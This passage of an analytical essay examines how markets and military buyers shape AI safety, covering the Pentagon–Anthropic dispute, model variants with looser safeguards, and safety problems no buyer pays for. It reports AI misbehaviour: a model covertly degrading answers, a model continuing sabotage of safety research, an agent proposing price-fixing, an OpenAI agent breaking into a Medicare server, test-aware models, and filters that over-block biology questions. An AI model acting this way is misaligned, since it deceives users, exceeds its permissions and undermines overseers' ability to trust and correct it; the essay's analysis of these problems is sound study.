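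This is a serious argument, because nobody can fully inspect a new model for what its developer has trained into it. The January strategy makes the problem worse, because a department that replaces its models within 30 days of each release has to trust the vendor again every time. Keeping a well-tested version for a year would protect the department from the vendor's later decisions during that year. The Pentagon might reasonably accept that risk because its enemies are updating their models too.

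The reasoning is also hard to limit to Anthropic, since other leading developers train models to refuse some requests. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. She also argued that Congress meant to stop people who subvert systems by deception, and that the law does not reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes.

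CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, agrees with Henderson, but it had already filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim in the petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of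 War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

For now, a developer that wants defence contracts has a reason to train fewer refusals into its models, or at least to get the government's approval for those it keeps. The Pentagon may be right that it can't rely on a model with limits it did not choose, but the label does little to help it find such limits in the models it still buys. Better tests would help more and would work on every vendor's models.

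### What the contracts contain

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, September 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that the news site obtained through a lawsuit. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed an agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to warfighting.

The agreements also cover some safety work. The companies promised to forecast risks from their next models, think up possible threats and join simulated crises with Pentagon staff. The Pentagon could in turn share test data from military tasks. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. The forecasts may still be useful, because developers know what they are about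 to release, but they don't replace independent assurance.

Two of the documents indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model would refuse military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision. The drafts are therefore evidence of what someone at the Pentagon wanted, but not of what OpenAI agreed to.

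A low refusal rate is a poor target on its own, because a developer could meet it by training a model to accept every request, including unlawful ones. It is reasonable to want fewer refusals if most of them are mistakes, as they may have been at the CDC. A better contract would set separate measures for how often the model wrongly refuses lawful requests and how often it wrongly accepts unlawful ones.

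OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, lets the company place engineers with military units. The contract also has a section on "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, though they don't include those companies' agreements for classified networks.

OpenAI says its contract with the Pentagon rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The wording may explain why the Pentagon would accept these limits after punishing Anthropic for similar ones. In the excerpt OpenAI published in February, the limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the government wrote the underlying rule. OpenAI says, however, that the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules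 as they stood at signing.

### Grok at the Pentagon

Hegseth announced in January 2026 that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, would run on Pentagon networks. In the preceding weeks, people had used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked it. The Pentagon had similarly announced xAI's contract in July 2025, days after Grok praised Hitler in public posts.

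A bank or an insurer would probably have waited for such a scandal to pass. The Pentagon's decision suggests that it cared more about having several capable models with few restrictions on their use. The offensive pictures were still evidence that xAI had struggled to predict or control what its model would do, which bears directly on steerability and reliability. That concern may not be obvious to a logistics officer, to whom the pictures may seem irrelevant, and a military version of Grok could have different settings.

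### An unlawful order

The difference between obedience and alignment is clearest when an order is wrong. Suppose an army occupies a town, and a colonel tells the route planner to send no food there until the residents hand over a wanted man. This would be collective punishment, which the Geneva Conventions prohibit.

The planner can carry out the order reliably, even while the enemy jams its navigation. It is obedient and, because it pursues the objective it has been given, steerable. It is also controllable, since a dispatcher could monitor the plan and cancel it, but this protects the town only if someone other than the colonel is watching and has the authority to intervene. Whether the planner is aligned is unclear, because the user intends the harm and the developer may not.

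NSPM-11 does not clearly resolve the conflict. It defines the chain of command as authority exercised "to accomplish a lawful objective", and it requires AI systems to operate lawfully. The colonel's order would therefore fall outside the chain of command, and an any-lawful-use clause would not permit it either. But if the developer had trained the planner to refuse, it would arguably have gained the power to prevent the use of a military system, which the memorandum forbids companies from having. A refusal that the military had requested and tested would avoid this problem.

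Unlawful orders are hard to refuse reliably because they can look the same as lawful ones. The colonel may type "no deliveries to the town this week", which is also what a careful officer would type if the road were mined. Suppose the planner receives 10,000 orders, ten of them unlawful, and it recognises nine of those ten but misjudges 1% of the lawful orders. It would then object to about 109 orders, of which only nine were unlawful.

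If the planner refused all 109 suspicious orders, about 100 legitimate deliveries would be late, and soldiers might go without ammunition. It could instead hold each order briefly and alert a military lawyer. At ten minutes per order, reviewing them would take about 18 hours of lawyers' time. A log that the colonel can't alter would help investigators later if he overruled the lawyer.

The planner could also pretend to comply and secretly send the food. The residents would eat, but this is the behaviour the Pentagon has most reason to fear, because a model that deceives its commander for a good reason could also do so for a bad one. An open refusal at least leaves people in charge, and they can take the job away from the model. The appeals court's definition of manipulation covers both hidden sabotage and an open refusal that the developer trained into the model.

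American soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders. A commander who wants to starve a town needs drivers, clerks and guards, and some of them may refuse or report him. If software takes over their jobs, this protection weakens unless the military builds a replacement.

### Britain's armed forces

Britain asks for many of the same technical properties but puts more weight on who is responsible. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI lists reliability as one of five principles, along with human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, and reducing bias and harm. The policy does not rule out AI in weapons, but it requires human involvement suited to the context in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets.

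Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable AI in Defence* (2024), turns the principles into instructions. Each main defence organisation appoints a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams assess ethical risks as well as technical ones, and the riskiest projects need higher-level approval. Under these rules, a named official should already have considered what happens when someone gives the truck planner an unlawful order.

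These written rules don't show that British forces would accept a slower or weaker model for the sake of safety. Britain also has less power over developers than the United States does. When Fable became unavailable in June, the British government could only lobby for an exemption. A British commander who relies on an American model may have a contract that bars the vendor from interfering, but it would not bind the US government.

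### What military money pays for

Armed forces have paid for research on robustness for years. In 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception. It funded defences against inputs designed to fool a model, such as a pattern on a vehicle that makes software misidentify the vehicle. Researchers published some of the test tools, so hospitals and carmakers can use them too.

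NSPM-11 directs agencies to prioritize research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability, and to develop standard methods for testing national security AI. The White House also wants a test range for these systems. Much of this work depends on funding from Congress.

Military and developer interests overlap most on security. The memorandum tells agencies to help companies protect their most advanced technology from theft, including by sharing intelligence, vetting staff and attacking their defences as a test. A developer protecting its weights from another country's spies would struggle to buy this help elsewhere. Keeping a dangerous model from thieves also benefits the wider public.

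The military also has a strong reason to fund control research, which looks for ways to use AI safely even if the model may be working against its users. An enemy might plant false data in a model's training set or a hidden instruction in a document the model reads. In his memo, Michael worried that a vendor could build hidden biases and back doors into a model. Tests that could find a deliberately hidden behaviour might also find one that arose by accident in training, and finding those is among the hardest problems in alignment.

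Other customers may not benefit from this research, because the military can classify the results. Secrecy is sometimes justified, since a method for finding back doors also helps anyone who wants to hide one that is harder to find. The Pentagon's preference for speed may further limit the benefit, because even an excellent test helps little if the Barrier Removal Board can waive it.

Military demand for AI safety is weakest where it would protect people outside the armed forces. The Intercept reported that when a journalist asked Amodei whether Anthropic's models had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren in Iran, he said he did not know. Armed forces have reasons to avoid killing civilians, including the law, conscience and the anger such deaths cause. But a missed enemy launcher can kill their own soldiers, so a commander may accept a system that marks too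 many buildings as targets. The families in those buildings are not party to the contract, and secrecy may keep them from learning that a model was involved.

Citizens of the buyer's own country also have little protection if the government misuses a system that works perfectly. Anthropic's limit on surveillance covered only Americans, and the Pentagon excluded the company after it refused to drop it. A ministry that wants an obedient model has no obvious reason to pay for one that might refuse its orders.

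## Selling different safeguards to different customers

A developer can sell one model variant to an army that wants fewer refusals and another to a school that wants more. A variant is a version of a model trained, configured or released differently for one group of customers. Variants let a developer satisfy more buyers, but they also let it limit a safeguard to the customers who want it.

### From separate training to identity checks

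The most thorough method is to train a separate version of the model. In June 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies, built using the agencies' feedback. These models refuse less when working with classified information. They can run in top secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*. An intelligence analyst may need a summary of a secret document, but an ordinary model might treat the document as a leak and refuse. The Pentagon drafts asking OpenAI to minimise refusals suggest that other developers face similar demands.

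Separate training can leave outsiders unsure how a model is supposed to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants its models to have, covers the company's main general-access models. Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it, and Claude Gov is probably one of them.

Filters are easier to adjust because they are separate programs that check requests and answers. Microsoft's cloud has four filters, for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, which by default block anything of medium severity or worse. Customers can set each filter to one of three levels, separately for requests and answers, but need Microsoft's approval to switch one off. These eight settings allow 6,561 combinations, so a customer may well choose one that nobody has tested. Google offers similar filters for its Gemini models. On recent models they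 are off by default, but customers can't disable the protections against child sexual abuse material.

Developers also let operators, the companies that build products on a model, change its behaviour through written instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for model behaviour, sets out a "chain of command" for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, operators and users. A language school can tell the model to speak only French, and a student can ask it for shorter answers, but neither can override OpenAI's rule against helping to build a biological weapon.

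Some of these settings depend on the user's age. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, but OpenAI then postponed the feature.

The same model can be safer in one app than in another because operators write their own instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a report on the model's tests, notes that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. Anthropic largely fixed this by changing the standing instructions in its own app. A company that builds a counselling service on the same model doesn't get those instructions automatically, even though its users may need them more.

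A usage-policy exception changes what a customer may do but doesn't change the model. In 2024, Anthropic began to let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, while keeping its bans on uses such as disinformation and weapon design. The model can still refuse work that an exception allows, which may be one reason Anthropic later trained Claude Gov.

Finally, a developer can check who the customer is. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a pilot that combined stronger safeguards for all users with easier access for people who defend computer systems. By April 2026, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

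OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the models' answers differ at three levels of access. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write a working attack for a published software flaw and offered safer help, such as a scanner that checks for the flaw. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the attack but declined to try it on a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gives to a smaller group under stricter checks, did both. People with the most permissive access must also secure their accounts against phishing, because anyone who stole such an account would get the same access.

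Identity checks are better at establishing who a user is than what they intend to do. A verified engineer could still use GPT-5.5-Cyber to attack a former employer. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access will require it to be more confident about which systems users are targeting and whether they have permission.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic combined filters with identity checks when it released Fable 5 to everyone and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected organisations. Both use the same weights and cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

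Fable's filter for hacking uses a probe to examine the model's internal activity during every conversation. The probe passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. Other filters cover biology, chemistry and distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Fable's answers. When a request is blocked in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. Software that connects to Fable directly gets an error message unless the operator has arranged for another model to take over.

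Anthropic deliberately made the filters too broad so that fewer dangerous requests would get through. The filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they affected biologists much more, because Fable initially blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

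Customers complained about these interventions, and the founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of them (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). In August, Anthropic changed the biology filter to intervene about 85% less often. In September, with Fable 5.1, the company cut interventions over hacking by around 60% per session for users of its coding tool.

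Part of the improvement came from filters that better recognised harmless requests. But Anthropic also loosened the safeguard. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* says the new model is allowed to search for software flaws, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. Anthropic had promised at launch to narrow the filters, so the complaints may only have sped up the change.

Large customers also won a change in monitoring. In June, Anthropic adopted a policy of keeping all business traffic on these models for 30 days so that it could spot attacks spread over many requests. In September, it announced a system, developed with more than 100 customers, that keeps the data on the customer's cloud servers. Until the system is ready, eligible companies can use Fable with no data retention. Under the new system, the customer's staff normally do any human review. This protects trade secrets, but the review will work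 badly if the customer is misusing the model.

### What developers test and publish

A test of one variant may reveal little about another, so it matters which one a developer tested. The amount of public evidence varies widely.

| Variant | Testing | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | "The same rigorous safety testing" as other Claude models | No results in the announcement |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Hacking tasks and early trials with partners | Sample answers and access rules |
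| Claude Mythos 5 | Full tests of abilities and alignment | Detailed system card |
| Claude Fable 5 | Attacks on its filters and a smaller audit of its behaviour | Same system card |

Claude Gov can't have got the same results as the public models on every test, because a model designed to refuse less will score differently on any test that counts refusals. Anthropic may have good reasons to keep the details secret, but other customers and citizens have to take its word. The company also acknowledges that it has a limited view of how governments use its models, which makes it harder to test them realistically, for example for hidden behaviour that an outsider planted in the training data.

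OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, not more capable. Results for the ordinary GPT-5.5 are therefore a reasonable guide to the variant's capabilities, but not to which requests it will refuse.

Anthropic ran its main alignment audit on the shared model without Fable's filters, using about 2,900 simulated sessions in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. The audit of Fable with its filters on had only about 440 sessions, all attempts at misuse. Fable seemed harder to misuse than other recent Claude models, but Opus took over in more than half the conversations. A Fable customer may therefore be dealing with two models, so evidence about both is relevant.

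Outsiders also attacked the filters. Participants in a bug bounty, which pays people to report faults, found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Such a jailbreak would unlock a wide range of harmful answers. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

### Why a seller might make a product worse

Economists call selling several versions of a product "versioning". In *Monopoly and Product Quality* (1978), Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen analysed a monopolist whose customers value quality differently. The seller can't tell which customers value it most, so it offers a range of versions and lets them choose. Those who value quality most choose the best version. Buyers of the cheaper versions would pay for better quality than they get, but the seller doesn't offer it because a good cheap version would tempt the best version's buyers to switch.

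Sometimes the worse version costs the seller more to make. In *Damaged Goods* (1996), Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee describe an IBM laser printer that was nearly identical to a more expensive model, but IBM had added a component that halved its printing speed.

Selling a slowed printer alongside the fast one can benefit everyone. Suppose an office values the fast printer at $1,000 and a household values it at $400. If IBM sells only the fast printer, it earns most by charging $1,000 and ignoring the household. Now suppose IBM also sells a slowed printer, which is worth $500 to the office and $350 to the household. It can charge $350 for the slow one, but it has to cut the price of the fast one to $850 so that the office doesn't switch. IBM's revenue rises from $1,000 to $1,200, the office saves $150, and the household gets a printer.

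Fable and Mythos don't fit this pattern well. Both cost customers the same, and Anthropic decides who can use Mythos, so it doesn't need to make Fable worse to protect sales of a more expensive version. This supports Anthropic's claim that it restricted Fable for safety rather than to charge more for the full model.

One of Fable's original limits looked more like a damaged good. When the model detected work on building leading AI models, it gave deliberately weaker answers without telling the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reports that the original system card listed methods such as altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

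*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers accused Anthropic of secret sabotage, and that the company apologised and made the limit visible within about a day. Anthropic had argued that it did not want to speed up rivals whose models might be dangerous and have weaker safeguards. Critics pointed out that the limit also protected Anthropic's lead, since the company could still use the model for its own research. Either motive would lead to the same limit, so the limit alone doesn't show which mattered more.

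Unlike a household with a slow printer, Fable's users could not see that they were getting worse answers. They learned of it only because Anthropic had disclosed it in a 319-page document.

### How a second version removes or adds a safeguard

When all customers share one model, a safeguard that one group pays for protects everyone, but this can change if the developer offers a second version without the safeguard. The table's first column covers a safeguard that stops a model from writing sexual messages about real people. Employers want it because they may be liable if staff harass colleagues, while companies that make companion apps dislike it because some of their users want such messages. The second column covers a safeguard that blocks help with hacking. Ordinary companies want it in case a thief takes over an employee's account, while security firms dislike it because it interferes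 with their work. All figures in the table are invented and cover one year.

| | Sexual messages | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from buyers who want the safeguard | $5 million | $2 million |
| Loss from buyers who dislike it | $2 million | $4 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | $1 million | $1 million |
| Developer's gain if everyone gets it | $2 million | –$3 million |
| Extra cost of a second version | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
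| Developer's gain with two versions | $3.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Harm to outsiders prevented with one version | $24 million | None |
| Harm to outsiders prevented with two versions | $4 million | $30 million |

If the developer sold only one version, it would block sexual messages for everyone, because the employers' payments exceed the cost plus the lost business from companion apps. By selling two versions, it can remove the safeguard for the apps and earn another $1.5 million. The people the apps' users write about, who are not customers, lose protection worth $20 million.

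For hacking, the effect is the opposite. If the developer sold only one version, it would leave out the safeguard, because including it would lose too much business from security firms. Once the developer can exempt those firms, it gains by applying the safeguard to everyone else.

The cost of the second version matters in both cases. If it cost more than $2 million, the developer would not create a separate version for companion apps, and the people those apps' users write about would stay protected. Retraining and retesting a large model can be expensive, but switching off a filter costs almost nothing. Adjustable filters therefore make it easier to give customers exactly the safeguards they want, which helps outsiders only if those safeguards also protect them.

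### The case for variants

Developers have a good argument that offering variants makes strict safeguards practical. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic released Fable to the public less than three months after it considered all existing safeguards inadequate for such a capable model. If it had used one set of rules for everyone, it would have had to block security experts, give hacking tools to criminals, or withhold the model from the public for longer.

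Variants also reduce pointless refusals. A hospital chemist and an anonymous user may ask the same question about a toxin, and a filter can't distinguish a dangerous user from a legitimate one by the words alone. If the developer knows who is asking, it can help the chemist without loosening the public filter. Anthropic now has separate programmes for security experts and life scientists. Each lifts only the safeguards that obstruct the participants' work, so the scientists still can't use the model for hacking.

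A developer can also limit what a product does instead of who can use it. Anthropic uses Mythos 5.1 in a tool that scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs, so customers benefit from the model's hacking ability without being able to give it arbitrary tasks.

These arguments are strongest when a developer adds the permissive version to a strict default. They are weaker when it starts with a safeguard that applies to everyone and exempts whoever complains, because large customers can complain most effectively. Identity checks may also exclude people for reasons unrelated to risk. In September, only US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, so a hospital in Kenya could not get the same help to defend its computers, however trustworthy its staff were.

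### Refusals, honesty and hidden goals

Whether a safeguard reaches all customers or only those who pay for it depends first on who would be harmed without it, because few buyers will ask for a version with a fault that hurts them.

A developer also has more reason to build a safeguard into both versions if customers can easily pass on the permissive one, because the strict one then gives little protection. Sharing one set of weights increases the risk of leakage. Fable's extra filters are separate from the weights, so anyone who stole the weights would get the model without them. Anthropic admits that a highly skilled state attacker making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biology abilities without safeguards.

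Some properties are also much harder to switch off for one customer than others. The table applies these conditions to three of them.

| | Refusals | Honesty | No hidden goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers without it | Often outsiders | Usually the user | The buyer, the developer and outsiders |
| Buyers who want it removed | Many, for some topics | A few operators | Almost none |
| Can the developer remove it for one customer? | Easily | Partly | Not with a simple setting |
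| Likely result | Different for each group | Mostly shared | Shared, along with any faults |

Refusals are the easiest safeguard to vary by customer, as Claude Gov, GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos all show. More money for refusals in one market therefore does little to guarantee them in another.

Honesty is harder to vary by customer because most of it comes from training that all customers share. A bank that pays for a model that admits its mistakes also helps a student who uses the same model. But the person who writes a chatbot's instructions may not be the one who reads its answers. For example, a retailer might tell its chatbot not to mention a cheaper product. OpenAI has committed to designing its models' answers to benefit users and not to increase revenue, but the retailer has made no such promise. Fable's hidden limits show that a developer can also be less honest with a narrow group. The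 protests quickly ended that exception, which suggests that customers will object to being deceived if they find out.

Hidden goals are different because no customer would knowingly order a model that secretly works against them. Some evidence also suggests that a developer can remove refusals without creating such goals. For tests of dangerous abilities, Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 to help with almost anything. In about 1,450 simulated scenarios, this version harmed people when users asked it to, but its rate of harmful actions on its own initiative stayed very low, close to the original's. It also still pointed out weaknesses in its own work.

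This evidence is encouraging but limited. The audit did not give the model real computers to work on, and the model could have behaved better than usual if it recognised the test. Other kinds of training have wider effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and it then gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions. A developer who trains a special version for one customer should therefore repeat the alignment tests on that version, even if the change seems narrow.

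Every customer of a shared model is also exposed to its faults. When the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a record of earlier work that showed it sabotaging safety research, the model continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8, though it never started any itself. In a simulation of a vending business run by the company Andon Labs, Fable was the only one of three competing models to propose fixing prices. This never triggered its filters, which are designed to detect dangerous subjects rather than dishonest plans.

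If Anthropic corrects such faults in the shared model, customers of both versions benefit. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than Mythos 5 to ignore explicit limits or make excuses for its actions. Fable 5.1 has the same underlying model, so a bank that demanded this improvement would also have helped students, soldiers and scientists. But buyers can't demand that a developer fix a fault that neither of them has noticed.

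## Problems that no buyer pays to solve

An unnoticed fault in a shared model is one of several safety problems that may have no paying customer in any market. Businesses, consumers, users of open-weight models, governments and armies could each get everything they ask for, and these problems would remain. The argument for expecting this has four steps:

1. Developers mostly supply the safety properties that buyers pay for.
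2. Buyers pay to prevent a harm only if they would bear some of it and can check that the safeguard works.
3. Some problems fail one or both of these conditions in every market segment.
4. Developers therefore spend much less on these problems than a solution would be worth to society.

In the payment model, a problem gets no money if either the buyer's share of the harm or the chance of verification is zero. This assumes that nobody else, such as a government, a charity or the developer itself, pays instead.

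### A victim who bought nothing

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another government institute, then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password. It read parts of some internal files and created a small test file.

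| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the website | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 24 September | The prime minister discusses the breach at a press conference | 97 |

The harm seems to have been small. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the site held non-sensitive information and that there was no evidence of access to personal data. But Services Australia was not a party to any sale involving this agent. OpenAI was using it internally, without its public models' usual safeguards, so no customer's contract or approval step could have stopped it. A large customer would probably have had a named contact at OpenAI, but Services Australia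 got an email to an address for public tips, and its staff first looked at the email about 36 hours later.

OpenAI could have prevented the breach by limiting which websites its research agents could reach, but that would have slowed its own work, and much of the benefit would have gone to strangers. After the breach, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "unacceptable" and ordered an urgent review. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and offered support for the country's cyber defences. This pressure came from a government that can pass laws, and a family business whose website an agent had damaged would have had much less influence.

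### Models that behave well only during tests

A customer would suffer if an agent behaved well only when it recognised a test, but has almost no way to detect such behaviour. In March 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. It cautioned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concedes that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. The report still argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have a severe hidden fault that affects their behaviour everywhere.

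Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After reading the internal version of the report, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

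If specialists who have read the internal report cannot rule out hidden faults, a bank's validator has little chance of doing so. METR's main reason for reassurance will also weaken as models become more capable.

Greater access helped METR more than everyone else. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. It again found that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. For a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers must take them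 largely on trust.

Some people don't think METR deserves that trust. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, that METR shares a research centre with some of those employees, and that Anthropic can end METR's access at will. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit. These are fair criticisms, although METR's verdict on the risk report was not the one Anthropic would have chosen. Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review but removed nothing from it.

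### Catastrophic misuse and loss of control

Safeguards against catastrophic misuse, such as using a model to help make a biological weapon, are easier to check because a developer can pay experts to try to break them. But each customer would bear only a tiny share of the harm, so they have little reason to pay for these safeguards. Some customers, like the biologists who used Fable, would pay to have them removed.

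Loss of human control, in which AI systems pursue goals and people can no longer stop them, fails both conditions. Suppose such a disaster would cost the world $10 trillion, and a safeguard lowers its chance by one in 10,000 each year. The safeguard is worth $1 billion a year. A company that would bear $10 million of the loss should pay up to $1,000 a year for it. If the company had only a 1% chance of verifying that the safeguard works, it would pay $10. Even 100,000 such customers would pay only $1 million in total, a thousandth of what the safeguard is worth.

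The chance of verification may be lower than 1%. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies also don't make standardised claims about this risk that an auditor could confirm or refute.

### Concentrated power and the interests of AI systems

AI could concentrate power if, for example, a president replaced officials and soldiers with software that never refuses an order. In this case, the buyer wants the concentration of power. The Pentagon's fear of back doors shows that buyers will pay to keep a model from secretly serving someone else, but they have little reason to pay for limits on what they themselves can order it to do.

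A developer could also gain power by using AI to speed up its own research until no rival can keep up. Customers would probably welcome the better models, at least until they had no other supplier to turn to. To judge how close this is, outsiders need to know how much AI is speeding up a developer's research, the subject of the assessment that Anthropic heavily redacted.

Possible harm to AI systems themselves is the most uncertain of these problems. If a model can suffer, the harm falls on the model, which has no money and no part in the sale. A customer who cared could not easily check how the model fares, because a developer can train it to sound content or to deny having feelings. Yet in August 2025, Anthropic let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. Few customers had probably asked for this, so it is slight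 evidence against the claim that developers supply only what buyers want.

### What company researchers publish

If developers mostly followed buyers' wishes, their research should reflect those wishes. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) analysed 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The team used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks in everyday use, such as misinformation, medical settings, persuasion and hallucination.

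These risks were covered in 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. Adjusted for shared authorship, six company papers dealt with behavioural risks such as sycophancy, and no paper from either group covered addiction or emotional relationships with AI. Strauss and colleagues partly blame commercial incentives, since a company that studies the harm its product does may produce evidence that could be used to sue it.

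However, the companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. If the neglect argument were right, we would expect little of this work, at least on dangers that no customer would notice. Strauss and colleagues attribute the focus partly to a belief among researchers that unlikely catastrophes deserve priority. On this evidence, developers may neglect a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot more than they neglect loss of control. But much alignment research also makes models better at following instructions, which customers do pay for, so we can't use the count to separate work motivated by concern about catastrophe from product development.

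Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort. Businesses pay for accuracy, yet only 24 company papers matched the keywords for it. Four papers in the whole database addressed moderation and filtering, although developers filter products that hundreds of millions of people use. Companies evidently do a lot of safety work without publishing it. Spending would be a better measure, but there seem to be no comparable public figures for the leading developers. Such figures would also be hard to interpret, because training a model to follow instructions could count as either safety or ordinary product work.

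### Motives other than sales

The claim that developers mostly supply what buyers pay for is the weakest step in the argument. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a public exchange between Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI safety policy. Amodei listed actions from the previous year that he said had lost the company sales or political goodwill. They included support for SB 53 (California's law on advanced AI), strong biological safeguards, the delayed release of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China.

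Calvin also noted that Anthropic had dropped a promise to slow or stop development on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable, and that it was spending heavily on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei called that spending ordinary business and defended the new policy as necessary flexibility.

The biological safeguards are the best evidence for Amodei's view, because they blocked paying customers and mainly protected people who were not customers. Mowshowitz accepts that the steps were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. The abandoned promise shows a possible limit to the company's goodwill. Amodei aims to influence the industry by example, which he thinks works much better from the frontier, so Anthropic can sacrifice some sales for safety but is unlikely to give up its place among the leaders.

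Employees also have some influence. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. Developers compete fiercely for researchers, so a threat to resign can matter more than a customer's complaint. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, though.

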